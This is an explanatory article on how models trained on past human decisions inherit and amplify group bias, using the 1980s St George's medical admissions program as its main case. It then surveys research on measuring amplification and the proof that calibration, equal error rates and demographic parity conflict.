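# Bias amplification in models trained on past decisions, and the fairness trade-offs in education and health

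## How a model learns group differences from past decisions

Schools, universities and health services use predictive models, which are computer programs that turn a person's recorded details into a score, such as the chance that a student will drop out or that a patient will fall seriously ill. Developers fit these models to records of past decisions, such as the marks graders gave, the treatments clinicians chose and the applicants selectors picked. The developer wants the model to learn some of the patterns in these decisions, such as a selection panel's preference for good exam results. Other patterns are differences in how people treated different groups. The model learns both kinds because nothing in the data distinguishes them.

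The admissions program at St George's Hospital Medical School in London is an early case, and it is simple enough to show every part of the process.

### The program at St George's

In the 1970s the school received roughly 2,000 applications a year for 150 places. Selectors read the forms, interviewed about a quarter of the applicants and offered places to about 70% of those they interviewed, so they rejected most applicants on the form alone. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and one of the selectors, set out to automate that first reading. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he wanted to save time and hoped to remove inconsistencies between selectors. He studied how his colleagues chose applicants, wrote a program to imitate their decisions and adjusted it. In 1979 the program and the panel graded the same applicants, and their grades correlated at 90–95%. By 1982 the program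 did all the initial selection.

The national application form did not ask about race, but the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. It sorted applicants into "Caucasian" and "non-Caucasian", and worsened the scores of women and of those it classed as non-Caucasian. According to IEEE Spectrum, the Commission for Racial Equality, which then enforced Britain's race relations law, later found a penalty of 15 points for a non-European name and an average of three points for being a woman.

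In *A racist episode a necessary reminder* (2020), Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, describes seeing the penalties applied in November 1986. He was walking past an office where an administrator was entering applications, and asked to see one candidate scored twice. The candidate scored 19 when entered as a white man, which meant an interview, and 37 when entered as a non-white woman with everything else unchanged, which meant rejection. High scores were bad, so the penalties added points, though later accounts describe the points as "docked". The difference of 18 equals the sum of the two penalties.

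Collier and a colleague, the psychiatrist Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission. The Commission published its findings on 25 February 1988, and the school accepted that the allegations were proven, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1988). *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), a British Medical Journal editorial by Lowry and Macpherson, is the fullest contemporary summary. It reports that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants each year may have lost an interview purely because of sex or race. Younge's *Figure it out* (1995) gives the figure as up to 60 "non-Caucasian" candidates in one year. Franglen had assured an internal review that the rules would have only marginal effects, but 60 lost interviews is more than marginal when the school held about 500 a year.

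### Features, labels and training

A model's features are the details it takes in, which at St George's included exam results, sex, surname and place of birth. Its label is the recorded outcome it is trained to predict, in this case the panel's grading. A medical school presumably wants to know who will make a good doctor, but the files didn't record that, so the grading served as a proxy label, meaning a recorded outcome used in place of the one that matters.

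Franglen matched features to labels by hand. A modern developer leaves the same job to an optimisation routine, usually by empirical risk minimisation, which makes the model's average error over all training examples as small as possible. Write xᵢ for the features of applicant i, yᵢ for the panel's grading of that applicant and f(xᵢ) for the model's score. With squared error, training searches for the f that minimises

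(1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

over the n past applicants. Given enough data and a flexible enough model, the best f returns, for each combination of features, the average label of the people who had it.

Suppose equal numbers of men and women have identical exam results, but a panel gave the men 60 on average and the women 57. A model that ignores sex minimises its average squared error by scoring everyone 58.5. That score is 1.5 points from each group's average, which adds 1.5² = 2.25 to the error. A model that scores men 60 and women 57 avoids that extra error. Minimising error therefore produces a three-point penalty for women, even if nobody intends or notices it. This is how models come to "inherit the prejudices of prior decision makers", as Barocas and Selbst put it in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016).

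Deleting the sensitive feature often fails to help because a learning algorithm can infer group membership from other features, as the essay *How big data is unfair* explains. At St George's, a surname and a birthplace were enough to infer it. Selectors may have responded to surnames too. McManus, Richards and colleagues (1995), in *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups*, followed 6,901 people who applied to Britain's 28 medical schools in 1990 and found that having a European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did.

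The group differences a model learns depend heavily on the choice of label. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, prove that a model trained on a biased decision-maker's records can favour the group that the decision-maker disfavoured. Their result requires that the true outcome is recorded only for the people selected, that the decision-maker holds one group to a stricter threshold, and that the decision-maker can see something informative that the records leave out.

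In an admissions example with invented numbers, men and women have the same grades on file. Within each sex, equal numbers of applicants have a 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% chance of passing their finals. The panel can judge each applicant's chance from impressions that nobody writes down. It admits men if their chance is at least 60%, but women only if theirs is at least 80%.

- A model trained to predict *the panel's decision* scores men at 80% and women at 40%, because the panel admitted four-fifths of the men and two-fifths of the women.
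- A model trained to predict *passing finals*, using admitted students only, scores men at 75% and women at 85%, because the women who got in had cleared a higher bar.
- A model trained on the finals label, but with every rejected applicant *counted as a failure*, scores men at 60% and women at 34%.

The true average is 70% for both sexes, so the same biased panel yields a model that penalises women or one that favours them, depending on which label the developer trains it to predict. Rambachan and Roth assume that the outcome is measured fairly, which would not hold if examiners were biased. This assumption did not matter at St George's, because its program imitated the panel's decisions. In that case, Rambachan and Roth's theory predicts that the model simply inherits the panel's bias.

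### Cut-offs, base rates and two kinds of error

To turn scores into decisions, someone must set a cut-off, the value beyond which an applicant gets an interview. Judging those decisions also requires knowing whether each applicant really has the outcome in question. The share of a group that has the outcome is the group's base rate.

Suppose 40 of 100 applicants would do well at medical school, a base rate of 40%. A program picks 30 people for interview, and 27 of them are among the 40. It misses the other 13 who would have done well, so its false negative rate is 13/40, or 32.5%. It also picks 3 of the 60 who would not, so its false positive rate is 3/60, or 5%. A more lenient cut-off would lower the false negative rate and raise the false positive rate. Which error matters more depends on the use. In admissions, a false negative can keep a capable applicant out of medicine, while in a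 program that flags students for extra help, a false positive may do very little harm.

St George's could not have calculated either rate, because nobody learns how a rejected applicant would have done. The one indirect clue comes from clearing, the late round that fills leftover places once exam results are out. Younge reports that 37% of the school's "non-Caucasian" entrants came in this way, against 11% of "Caucasian" entrants. Many of the 37% seem to have been capable applicants whom the school had passed over in the earlier round. Clearing also hid the problem, because it kept the student body looking mixed. Lowry and Macpherson note that 12% of St George's students had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster Medical School.

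### Reproduction, amplification and unequal errors

The editorial on St George's called the program a reflection of existing bias, while a 2013 blog post on the same case, listed in the AI Incident Database, is titled "Computers which magnify our prejudices". Taken strictly, these descriptions conflict. Published work on biased models is often just as imprecise, using "amplification" for at least three different things.

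Suppose a panel selected 30 of every 100 applicants from group A and 20 of every 100 from group B, a gap of 10 percentage points. Three models trained on its records might behave as follows.

| | Selected from A | Selected from B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past panel | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Model showing reproduction | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Model showing amplification | 32 | 14 | 18 |
| Model showing unequal errors | 30 | 30 | 0 |

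Reproduction means that the gap in the model's output equals the gap in its training data. Bias amplification means that the output gap is larger, here 18 points compared with 10 in the data. The next section covers several formal measures of amplification. Both terms compare a model with its own training data, not with the truth about the people involved, so a model can reproduce a gap that was unjust from the start or one that reflected a real difference.

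A model makes unequal errors when it is wrong more often, or in a more harmful direction, for one group than for another. Unlike a gap in selection rates, this depends on the true outcomes. The last model in the table selects 30 people from each group, so it would look fair to someone who compared only selection rates. But if 40 people in each group are capable of doing well, and the model selects 27 of them in A and only 18 in B, its false negative rate is 32.5% for A and 55% for B.

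Differences in group size are a common source of unequal errors. *How big data is unfair* points out that a model generally improves with more training examples, so it tends to serve smaller groups worse. Empirical risk minimisation adds to this because it minimises the average error across all training examples. If a group supplies 5% of the examples, halving its average error from 10 points to 5 lowers the overall average by 0.25 points. The same reduction for a group that supplies 95% lowers it by 4.75 points.

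### Was the program "merely reflecting" the panel?

Lowry and Macpherson took the 90–95% correlation as proof that the program added no bias of its own and was "merely reflecting" what the selectors already did. Writers have repeated this judgement ever since. For example, *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes the case as one of biased training data.

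The correlation does not show that the program added no bias of its own. If an unbiased panel's gradings had a standard deviation of 10 points, a program could copy them exactly except for taking 10 points off every member of a group that makes up 15% of applicants, and its scores would still correlate with the panel's at 0.94. The program alone would have introduced that severe penalty. A correlation over all applicants is therefore very weak evidence of how a program treats a minority of them. IEEE Spectrum instead describes the figure as the share of cases in which the program and panel agreed. On that reading, they disagreed on 5–10% of 2,000 applicants, or 100 to 200 people a year, which could include all 60 who may have lost interviews.

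Comparing the panel's own interview rate for each group in 1979 with the program's would settle whether the program reproduced the panel's bias or amplified it, but the editorial does not give the panel's rates. Other evidence, some of it fairly good, supports reproduction. Franglen told the internal review that the rules came from earlier admissions data. Burke and Collier had published a paper in 1986 showing racial and sexual discrimination in selection across London's medical schools, according to City St George's *Remembering Dr Aggrey Burke FRCPsych*. In the national cohort that McManus and colleagues followed, who applied after St George's had scrapped its program, ethnic minority applicants were still 1.46 times less likely to be accepted, so human selectors plainly produced such gaps without the program. Reproduction is the best-supported reading of St George's, while amplification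 remains possible but unproven. The clearing figures suggest unequal errors but do not measure them.

Even a model that perfectly reproduces a panel's average behaviour can widen the gap in selection rates between groups, because it removes the panel's inconsistency. Selectors disagree with one another, and with themselves from one week to the next. A model trained on their decisions can smooth this out, which Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, count among the attractions of the method. Suppose a panel's gradings are normally distributed in each group with a standard deviation of 10 points, and group B averages five points lower than group A. If the panel interviews the top 25% of group A, the same cut-off gives interviews to 12.0% of group B. Suppose a program then replaces the panel, predicting its average grading with a correlation of 0.9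 with the actual gradings within each group. The five-point gap stays, but the standard deviation of the scores shrinks to nine points because the random part has gone. With the cut-off reset to interview 25% of group A, the program interviews 10.9% of group B.

This is amplification in the strict sense, though only by about one percentage point, and it comes from consistency alone. If the panel were more erratic, giving a correlation of 0.7, the figure for group B would fall to 8.2%. The correlation of 90–95% at St George's suggests that if the program amplified the panel's bias in this way, it did so only slightly.

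Replacing many selectors with one model also changes which applicants are rejected. Suppose half the selectors deduct 30 points for a foreign name and half deduct none. A model fitted to their gradings learns the average penalty, 15 points, and applies it to every applicant with a foreign name. Two such applicants who would otherwise clear the bar by 20 and 10 points used to have a 50% chance each, depending on who read the form. Under the model, the first always gets through and the second never does. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) makes the general point for hiring that, with a fixed number of jobs, a shared algorithm leaves as many people without one as a variety of algorithms would, but probably different people.

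Their target is the worry, most closely associated with Creel and Hellman's *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2021), that one system replacing thousands of deciders can shut the same people out everywhere. This worry has little relevance to St George's, where the program served one school. This kind of exclusion is not yet common in hiring, according to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), a study of applicants screened by one vendor's models. The vendor had 42 models that were each used by more than one employer, but very few applicants were screened by the same model twice.

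Adding more selectors would have been only a partial remedy. Ohio State University's medical school went from two screeners to sixty, and *College competitiveness and medical school exam performance* argues in defense of the change that each person's bias then counts for less. This works for individual quirks but not for a bias that the selectors share. If sixty people each add 15 points to an applicant's score for a foreign name, the average addition is still 15 points.

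The program altered two further things, and they pull in opposite directions. It made the bias harder to question. A senior committee reviewed the program before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong, Collier writes, and when the administrator William Evans raised concerns in 1984, a manager told him to keep them confidential. The Commission found that many staff had no idea what the program contained. A panel's habits can also drift as its members change, whereas the program went on applying rules fitted to gradings from the 1970s until someone rewrote them. (Franglen's reply when Collier confronted him, "It used to be worse", may mean that he had already softened them once.)

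Yet the program also made the bias far easier to prove. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that we can test what a screening rule would have decided had one feature been different, which we cannot do with a person. Collier ran this test in one office, with one application form. Cross-examining a panel member could not have produced the numbers 19 and 37. But somebody has to have access to the rule and think of running the test, and at St George's that took four years.

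The school scrapped the program and offered places to three applicants it had rejected. The Commission recommended adding a question about racial origin to application forms, because nobody could compare acceptance rates without that information. National monitoring began in 1990.

Medical schools have since returned to the idea, for Franglen's reasons. *Using artificial intelligence in medical school admissions screening* describes a model for the Zucker School of Medicine in New York, which receives over 5,000 applications a year for about 100 places, and cites inconsistency among human screeners as one reason for building it. At New York University, manual screening took more than 6,000 hours of faculty time a year, according to the AAMC's *AI will now read your medical school application*. *Which medical schools use AI to screen applications*, by the admissions consultancy MedEdits, reports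 that the university's model learned from past faculty decisions and that Marc Triola, who led the work, has acknowledged that it inherits the faculty's biases along with their expertise. The developers then ran the model on a new year's applicants and compared its output with human reviews of the same files. Franglen ran the same kind of test in 1979. Overall agreement cannot reveal a penalty on a small group unless the developers also break the results down by group.

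## Experiments that measure amplification during training

Replacing the panel at St George's with a consistent program could have widened the gap between groups by about a percentage point. The same process can widen a gap much further when a model has little information about each person beyond their group.

### What a cut-off does to a gap

Suppose a school's records show that teachers recommended 60% of group A and 40% of group B for an advanced class. If no other feature helps predict the recommendation, the best a model can do is give each student in A a 60% chance and each student in B a 40% chance. These probabilities reproduce the 20-point gap. But the school needs a yes or no for each student. If it recommends everyone whose probability is above 50%, it recommends all of group A and none of group B, and the gap grows to 100 points.

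This rule is also the most accurate one available, matching the teachers' recommendation for 60% of the students in each group. Recommending students at random at the old rates would keep the gap at 20 points but match the teachers only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A developer who picks the rule with the fewest errors will therefore pick the one with the 100-point gap.

Better features change the result. Suppose the model also has the result of a pass-or-fail test, which matches the teachers' decision for a fixed share of students. This share is the same in both groups, and the same for recommended and rejected students. The most accurate rule then behaves as follows.

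| Test agrees with teachers for | Recommended from A | Recommended from B | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% of students | 100% | 0% | 100 points | 60% |
| 65% | 53% | 47% | 6 points | 65% |
| 80% | 56% | 44% | 12 points | 80% |
| 100% | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 100% |

When the test agrees with the teachers less than 60% of the time, group membership is the better predictor, and the most accurate rule ignores the test. Above 60%, the most accurate rule uses only the test, and the gap falls below the original 20 points because the test's mistakes push both groups' rates towards 50%. Real features are more detailed than a single pass or fail, so real gaps would change more gradually.

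The problem remains when the number of places is fixed. With no informative feature, every student in A outranks every student in B, so if the class has room for a fifth of the students, all the places go to A.

In *Mind the Gap*, Plecko and Bareinboim (2024) separate the part of a gap that a decision rule inherits from the part that the cut-off adds. In their example, a company used to hire 49% of female applicants and 51% of male applicants. A model that uses these rates as scores, with a 50% cut-off, hires every man and no women. Each applicant's "margin complement" is the decision (1 or 0) minus the score, which is +0.49 for each man and −0.49 for each woman. The gap in decisions is the gap in scores (2 points) plus the gap in margin complements (98 points). They prove that the gap in scores equals the gap in real outcomes if the score is the best possible one and no unrecorded factor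 confounds the relationships between group, features and outcome.

The split also works for each route by which group membership affects the decision. In a simplified version of another of their examples, 70% of the men and 50% of the women who applied to a company had a doctorate. The company hired 60% of applicants with a doctorate and 10% of those without, regardless of sex, so it hired 45% of the men and 35% of the women. A model that doesn't use sex and has a 50% cut-off hires everyone with a doctorate and nobody else. It therefore hires 70% of the men and 50% of the women, doubling the gap from 10 to 20 percentage points.

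This matters legally because American employers can defend a requirement that disadvantages one group by showing that the business needs it. Plecko and Bareinboim describe two versions of this defence. The weak version excuses only the inherited gap (10 points here), while the strong version also excuses what the cut-off adds. A court that accepts the doctorate as a fair requirement would still have to choose between the two versions.

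They also analyse intensive-care records from a Boston hospital and suppose that clinicians keep the riskier half of patients in the most acute unit. Race itself lowered Black patients' chance of a place in that unit, and the cut-off lowered it further. Differences in age, diagnosis and other health measures raised it. A comparison of overall rates would have mixed these effects.

### From cooking photographs to a directional measure

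Researchers first measured amplification systematically in image recognition. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a model to name the activity in a photograph and the kind of person doing it. Men were the cooks in 33% of the training images of cooking, but the trained model labelled the cook as a man in only 16% of the images it classified as cooking. The gap between women's and men's shares doubled, from 34 percentage points to 68.

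Their measure starts from a bias score. For an activity o and a gender g, with c(o, g) the number of images in which they occur together, the score is

b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ c(o, g′)

where the sum runs over both genders. For each activity they take the gender with more than half of the training images, subtract its training score from its score in the model's predictions, and average the results. The mean was 0.050 across 212 activities, and 0.036 across 66 objects in a second dataset, COCO.

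Amplification varied a lot between activities, and only 46% of them showed any. It was stronger where the training data were already lopsided, averaging 0.072 for activities in which one gender had over 70% of the images. The task was also hard, and the model got the activity and the roles right only about 24% of the time. This fits the school example, in which the model relies on group membership because the other evidence is weak.

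To reduce amplification, Zhao and colleagues adjusted the predictions across a whole batch of images, aiming to keep each activity's gender ratio within five points of the training ratio. This cut amplification by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, and lowered accuracy by about 0.1 points or less. Because the method adjusts many predictions together, a school could use it on a year's applications, but a hospital that must decide about each patient on arrival could not.

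In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) found serious faults in the measure, including that it ignores group size. Suppose a school has 90 students in group A and 30 in group B, and teachers recommended 30 from A (33%) and 20 from B (67%). The teachers favoured B, but the measure treats the class as biased towards A because A supplied 30 of the 50 recommended students. A model that recommends everyone in B and nobody in A then scores −0.6, which counts as a large *reduction* in bias.

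This happened in COCO, which has about 2.5 times as many men as women. Men appear in 56% of the images with ovens, which is less than their share of the images overall, but the measure still classes ovens as a male object. When the model under-predicted men near ovens, the measure recorded a decrease in bias.

The measure also cannot show which prediction went wrong. Men's share of the images with keyboards rose from 70% in the training data to 83% in the predictions. Wang and Russakovsky found that the model predicted too few keyboards in images of men. The share rose because the model labelled too many people near keyboards as men, so a developer who worked on the keyboard detector would have been fixing the wrong part.

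Their replacement handles each direction separately. To measure how group affects the predicted outcome, they calculate for each group a and outcome t

Δ = P(model predicts t | a) − P(t | a)

They keep the sign of Δ if the group has the outcome more often in the data than chance would give, and reverse it if less often. They then average over all groups and outcomes. With two groups and one yes-or-no outcome, the result is half the growth in the gap between the groups. The advanced class with the 50% cut-off, whose gap grew by 80 points, scores 0.40. The model that recommends all of B and none of A now scores +0.33.

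Wang and Russakovsky also showed that measured amplification depends heavily on the cut-off. Zhao and colleagues' object model labelled 75.6% of people as men when the true figure was 71.2%. When they moved the cut-off so that the two shares matched, amplification on the original measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001. The batch adjustment had only reduced it to 0.021. Positive and negative errors can cancel in the original measure, so the model may still have treated some objects unfairly. But the drop suggests that the cut-off caused much of the average amplification that made the COCO result famous.

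### Controlling the bias

Photographs from the web contain too many associations for anyone to isolate a cause, so Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) built a task in which they chose the bias themselves (*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*). They took standard sets of small images, such as clothes or animals, and randomly assigned half of the object types to a "positive" class and half to a "negative" class, which the model had to predict. They then created two groups by inverting the colours of some images.

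The researchers set the bias with a parameter ε, inverting positive images at a rate of 1/2 − ε and negative images at a rate of 1/2 + ε. With ε = 0.3, that is 20% of the positive images and 80% of the negative ones, so inversion is a useful but imperfect clue to the class. Inversion is very easy to detect, and a network trained to do so was right for 100% of the clothing images and 96% of the images in CIFAR-100, a harder set.

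The models added no bias when the training data had none (ε = 0), but they consistently amplified moderate bias. Hall and colleagues repeated each main experiment at least 20 times, which matters because Wang and Russakovsky had found that models with nearly identical accuracy can differ a lot in amplification from one training run to the next.

They then varied the model's capacity, meaning how complicated a pattern it can fit. They changed the number of layers, the width of the layers and the weight decay, a form of regularisation that limits capacity by penalising large weights. In each case, the relation between capacity and amplification was V-shaped, with the least amplification at a middling capacity. They conjecture that a small model relies on inversion because it cannot extract much else, while a very large model can recognise the objects but also uses inversion to become more confident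 in its answers, which lowers its training error.

Accuracy was highest with a weight decay of about 0.00019, while amplification was lowest at about 0.00052. A developer who tunes only for accuracy would therefore leave some avoidable amplification in the model. Tuning for both requires knowing each person's group, which many schools and hospitals either do not record or restrict the use of.

Amplification was also highest early in training, when the models quickly became accurate on images whose group and class usually went together but stayed inaccurate on the rest. It then fell as the models learned to recognise the objects, and rose slightly towards the end. More training data reduced amplification, except that models trained on very small sets also amplified little, possibly because they had not learned the association between group and class.

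Hall and colleagues suspected that the early peak arose because inversion was easier to recognise than the objects. They tested this by swapping the roles, so that the models had to predict inversion and the object type defined the group. The models then reduced the bias early in training. They also blended two photographs, one showing the class and one showing the group, and varied how visible each was. The models reduced the bias when the group photograph was faint and amplified it when the group photograph dominated. The advanced class has a similar crossover where the test becomes a better predictor than the group.

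This is the most useful finding for schools and hospitals, but it is hard to apply. A surname or postcode can easily reveal group membership, while academic promise or early disease is hard to detect from a record, and this combination favours amplification. Developers usually cannot change how hard either is to recognise, and measuring how easily a model recognises the group may mean building a model that predicts race or sex.

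### One model for two groups

The experiments so far compare rates of prediction. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, published in 2025, use the same word for a comparison of errors. They ask how much of the difference in error between two groups comes from training one shared model. Write R₁ and R₂ for the expected error on each group, f for a model trained on everyone, and f₁ and f₂ for models trained on each group alone. Their ratio is

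|R₂(f) − R₁(f)| / |R₂(f₂) − R₁(f₁)|

A value above one means that sharing a model widened the error gap. It measures unequal errors, and can exceed one even if the gap between the groups' average predictions does not change.

The ratio can exceed one even when the groups are the same size. Suppose two schools have equal numbers of students, and marks depend only on hours of study. An hour above the average adds one point at school A and four at school B, and study hours have a variance of 1 at A and 2 at B. With enough data, separate models would predict marks almost perfectly at both schools, so the error gap would be close to zero. A shared model uses one slope for both schools. The slope with the smallest total squared error is 3, which is closer to B's slope because study hours vary more at B and its students therefore have more influence on the fit. The mean squared error is then 4 at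 school A and 2 at school B.

Subramonian and colleagues derive formulas for the errors in ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, and in a version that imitates neural networks of different sizes. Limited data adds to the effect of the compromise between groups. When there were more features than training examples, the ratio peaked where the number of parameters equalled the number of examples, and it stayed above one for larger models. A hospital with thousands of measurements for each of a few hundred patients would have more features than examples.

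The effect of training time depended on the model's size. With a strong penalty or a short training time, the ratio was close to one. As the researchers weakened the penalty or simulated longer training, the ratio generally rose above one for models with more parameters than examples and fell below one for smaller models. Hall and colleagues found the most amplification at the start of training, but they measured something different, and their early peak came from an easy group clue that the balanced data in the theory lacked. Neither result supports a general rule to stop training early or to train for longer.

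Training one model on two groups can also narrow the gap in error between them. Subramonian and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red or green at random, then gave 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones a wrong label. A model trained only on green digits did much worse than one trained only on red. A model trained on both colours performed about equally well on each, because it could learn from the cleaner red labels. If one hospital's records are less reliable than another's, pooling them may narrow the error gap, provided that features relate to the outcome in the same way at both hospitals.

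Sarao Mannelli, Gerace and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Bias-inducing geometries*, using a different solvable model. When similar rules govern two groups, splitting the data by group tends to make predictions worse for the smaller one, because its model can't learn from the larger group's data. They also show that equal numbers don't guarantee equal accuracy, since a more varied group needs more examples. In their example of drug testing, researchers often justified leaving women out by citing the extra variation from hormonal changes, but their analysis implies that this variation is a reason to include more women.

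They suggest a compromise between pooling and splitting: training one model per group with a penalty that pulls the models' weights together. In their theory, this gave better accuracy for both groups than reweighting the data, and early tests on photographs of faces were promising.

### Newer measures and the step to real records

The directional measure can also miss amplification when the labelled data are balanced. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, selected COCO images so that men and women appeared equally often with each of 12 labelled objects. The directional measure was zero in every test because the labels showed no bias to amplify. Yet as the researchers masked more of the person, the model increasingly inferred gender from unlabelled objects, such as ski poles. Their alternative measure compares how well a second model can predict gender from the outcome, or the outcome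 from gender, in the data and in the first model's predictions. It rose from 0.02 to 0.10 as the masking increased.

For selection decisions, however, Tokas and colleagues recommend the older directional measure. If 200 men and 100 women apply for a job and a quarter of each group is hired, their own measure shows bias because the counts differ. The directional measure shows none because it compares rates, which makes more sense for admissions or referrals. *BRIDGE the Gap* uses this approach for the automated scoring of English learners, which a later section covers.

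Whether a model amplifies a disparity can also depend on whether the disparity is measured as a difference or a ratio. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reports that an ordinary logistic regression enlarged a racial disparity by 20.58% on records from COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. The figure compares ratios of favourable outcomes, and a disparity can grow by that measure while the difference in rates shrinks. If a model cuts two groups' selection rates from 10% and 5% to 4% and 1%, the difference shrinks from 5 points to 3, but the second group's rate falls from half of the first group's to a quarter.

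Wang and Russakovsky examined COMPAS's own scores and found almost no amplification at nearly every cut-off, but they found a large difference in false positive rates between two racial groups at every realistic cut-off.

The toy tasks show that training and cut-offs can enlarge a gap without any further human prejudice, and they show some conditions that make this more likely. They can't be used to predict how large the effect will be in a school or hospital. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that no existing theory lets a developer work out what training data would produce a chosen level of bias in a model's output, and that Hall and colleagues' results cover only controlled classification tasks.

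The labels in Hall and colleagues' task also differ from those in education and health. Inverting a photograph of a shirt does not change its correct label, so a perfectly accurate model is also fair. But a teacher's recommendation or a record of treatment may itself be biased, as the gradings at St George's were. The survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) points out that removing amplification only returns a model to the level of bias in its training data.

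A school or hospital can test its own model by comparing the gap between groups in the recorded labels, the model's scores and the final decisions. It should measure all three gaps on the same people, none of whom were in the training data. Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, warn that existing measures fail when the people in the test differ from those in the training data, because a change in the population can look like amplification. If the gap is wider in the scores than in the labels, the model is the cause, and retraining it several times will show whether the increase is more than chance. If the gap is wider in the decisions than in the scores, the cause is the cut-off score, which the school or hospital can change without retraining the model.

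## Why three fairness criteria cannot all be met

After measuring the gaps between groups, a school or hospital has to decide which are unfair. The three most discussed criteria are demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration within groups. Each is reasonable, but no model can meet all three when base rates differ between groups.

### What each criterion protects

Suppose a school district uses a model to estimate each student's chance of dropping out and offers tutoring to the students the model flags.

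Demographic parity means the model flags the same share of every group. It appeals to people who think groups should share help or opportunities equally, or who distrust the records that show a difference between groups. A clinic that met this criterion would invite the same share of each ethnic group for a diabetes test.

A model has equal error rates when its false positive and false negative rates are the same in every group. The aim is for people with the same actual outcome to face the same risk of a mistake. For example, a student who is going to drop out should have the same chance of tutoring in any group, and a healthy patient's chance of a needless test should not depend on race.

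Calibration within groups means that among people given a score of 30%, about 30% have the outcome, in every group. Without calibration, a score of 30% could mean a 20% chance of the outcome in one group and a 40% chance in another. A doctor would then have an incentive to treat patients with the same score differently according to their group, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*.

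### The conflict in educational testing

American testing researchers found this conflict between fairness criteria 45 years before computer scientists did. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the testing research to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which led people to ask whether entrance and employment tests discriminated illegally.

In 1968 T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service published a definition of test bias that could be checked with data. A researcher fits one line that predicts college marks from test scores for all students. The test is biased with respect to a group if the line consistently predicts marks that are too high or too low for its members. This definition is close to calibration. Cleary compared scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test, with marks at three colleges and found little evidence of bias. Larger studies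 later found that the SAT predicted higher marks for Black students than they went on to get.

Thorndike objected in 1971 that any judgement of a test's fairness had to consider how a college used the test. Under his criterion, the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed should be the same in every group. If 40% of one group and 20% of another would succeed, a college that admits 20% of the first group should admit 10% of the second, using different cut-offs if necessary.

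In the same year, Darlington put the rival definitions into one notation, where A is group membership, R is the test score, Y is the later outcome and ρ is the correlation between two of them. Each definition permits a particular correlation between group and score. The last column shows this correlation when group and outcome correlate at 0.2 and score and outcome correlate at 0.5.

| Definition | Permitted correlation of group and score | Example |
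|---|---|---|
| Cleary's | ρ(A,Y) / ρ(R,Y) | 0.40 |
| Thorndike's | ρ(A,Y) | 0.20 |
| No link between group and score once the outcome is known | ρ(A,Y) × ρ(R,Y) | 0.10 |
| No link between group and score at all | 0 | 0 |

If the variables follow normal distributions, the third row matches equal error rates and the fourth matches demographic parity. Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions agree only if the test predicts the outcome perfectly or the outcome is unrelated to group. The definitions differ more as the test's predictions get worse.

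By 1976 Petersen and Novick had defined equal error rates in the modern form, and the field then largely abandoned the search for a formula. Hutchinson and Mitchell attribute this to the number of competing definitions and the lack of an agreed way to choose between them. Several of the researchers had concluded that each definition contained a value judgement that statistics could not settle. Governments still had to choose a definition. In 1981 the United States Employment Service began ranking each test-taker only against people of the same ethnic group, and in 1991 Congress banned the practice.

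### The proof

The conflict arose again in 2016 over COMPAS, a tool for scoring defendants. ProPublica showed that among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. The tool's defenders replied that it was calibrated. Both claims were correct, and Kleinberg and colleagues proved that no score could have satisfied both sides.

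For scores instead of yes-or-no decisions, two conditions on averages replace equal error rates. People who have the outcome should receive the same average score in both groups, and so should people who do not. For each group, p is the base rate, y is the average score of members who have the outcome, and x is the average score of the rest.

1. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to p. If 100 people have a score of 30%, their scores add up to 30, and 30 of them have the outcome. The same holds at every other score, so the scores of the whole group add up to the number of its members who have the outcome.
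2. The group's average score is also py + (1 − p)x. Setting this equal to p and rearranging gives (1 − p)x = p(1 − y).
3. If y is below 1, dividing gives x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p). The left side must be the same in both groups, because x and y are. The right side differs whenever the base rates differ, so y cannot be below 1.
4. If y is 1, then x is 0. Everyone with the outcome scores 100% and everyone else scores zero, which is perfect prediction.

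Suppose 20% of group A and 40% of group B will drop out, and the future dropouts in both groups have an average risk score of 60%. If the model is calibrated, the students who will stay average 10% in group A and 27% in group B. The students who stay in B have done nothing to cause their higher average, which comes from their group's higher dropout rate.

The proof applies to any method of producing scores, so a panel of teachers estimating each student's risk would face the same conflict. If groups have equal base rates, the conditions can all be met, but the simplest way to do so is to give everyone the same score, which would not help identify the students at risk.

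Demographic parity conflicts with both of the other criteria. Calibrated scores average 20% in group A and 40% in group B, so the averages cannot be equal. The share of a group that a model flags is p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR, where p is the group's dropout rate and FNR and FPR are its false negative and false positive rates. If the error rates are the same in both groups but the dropout rates differ, the shares differ too, unless the model flags students who will stay as often as students who will drop out. Even a perfect model violates demographic parity, since it flags 20% of A and 40% of B.

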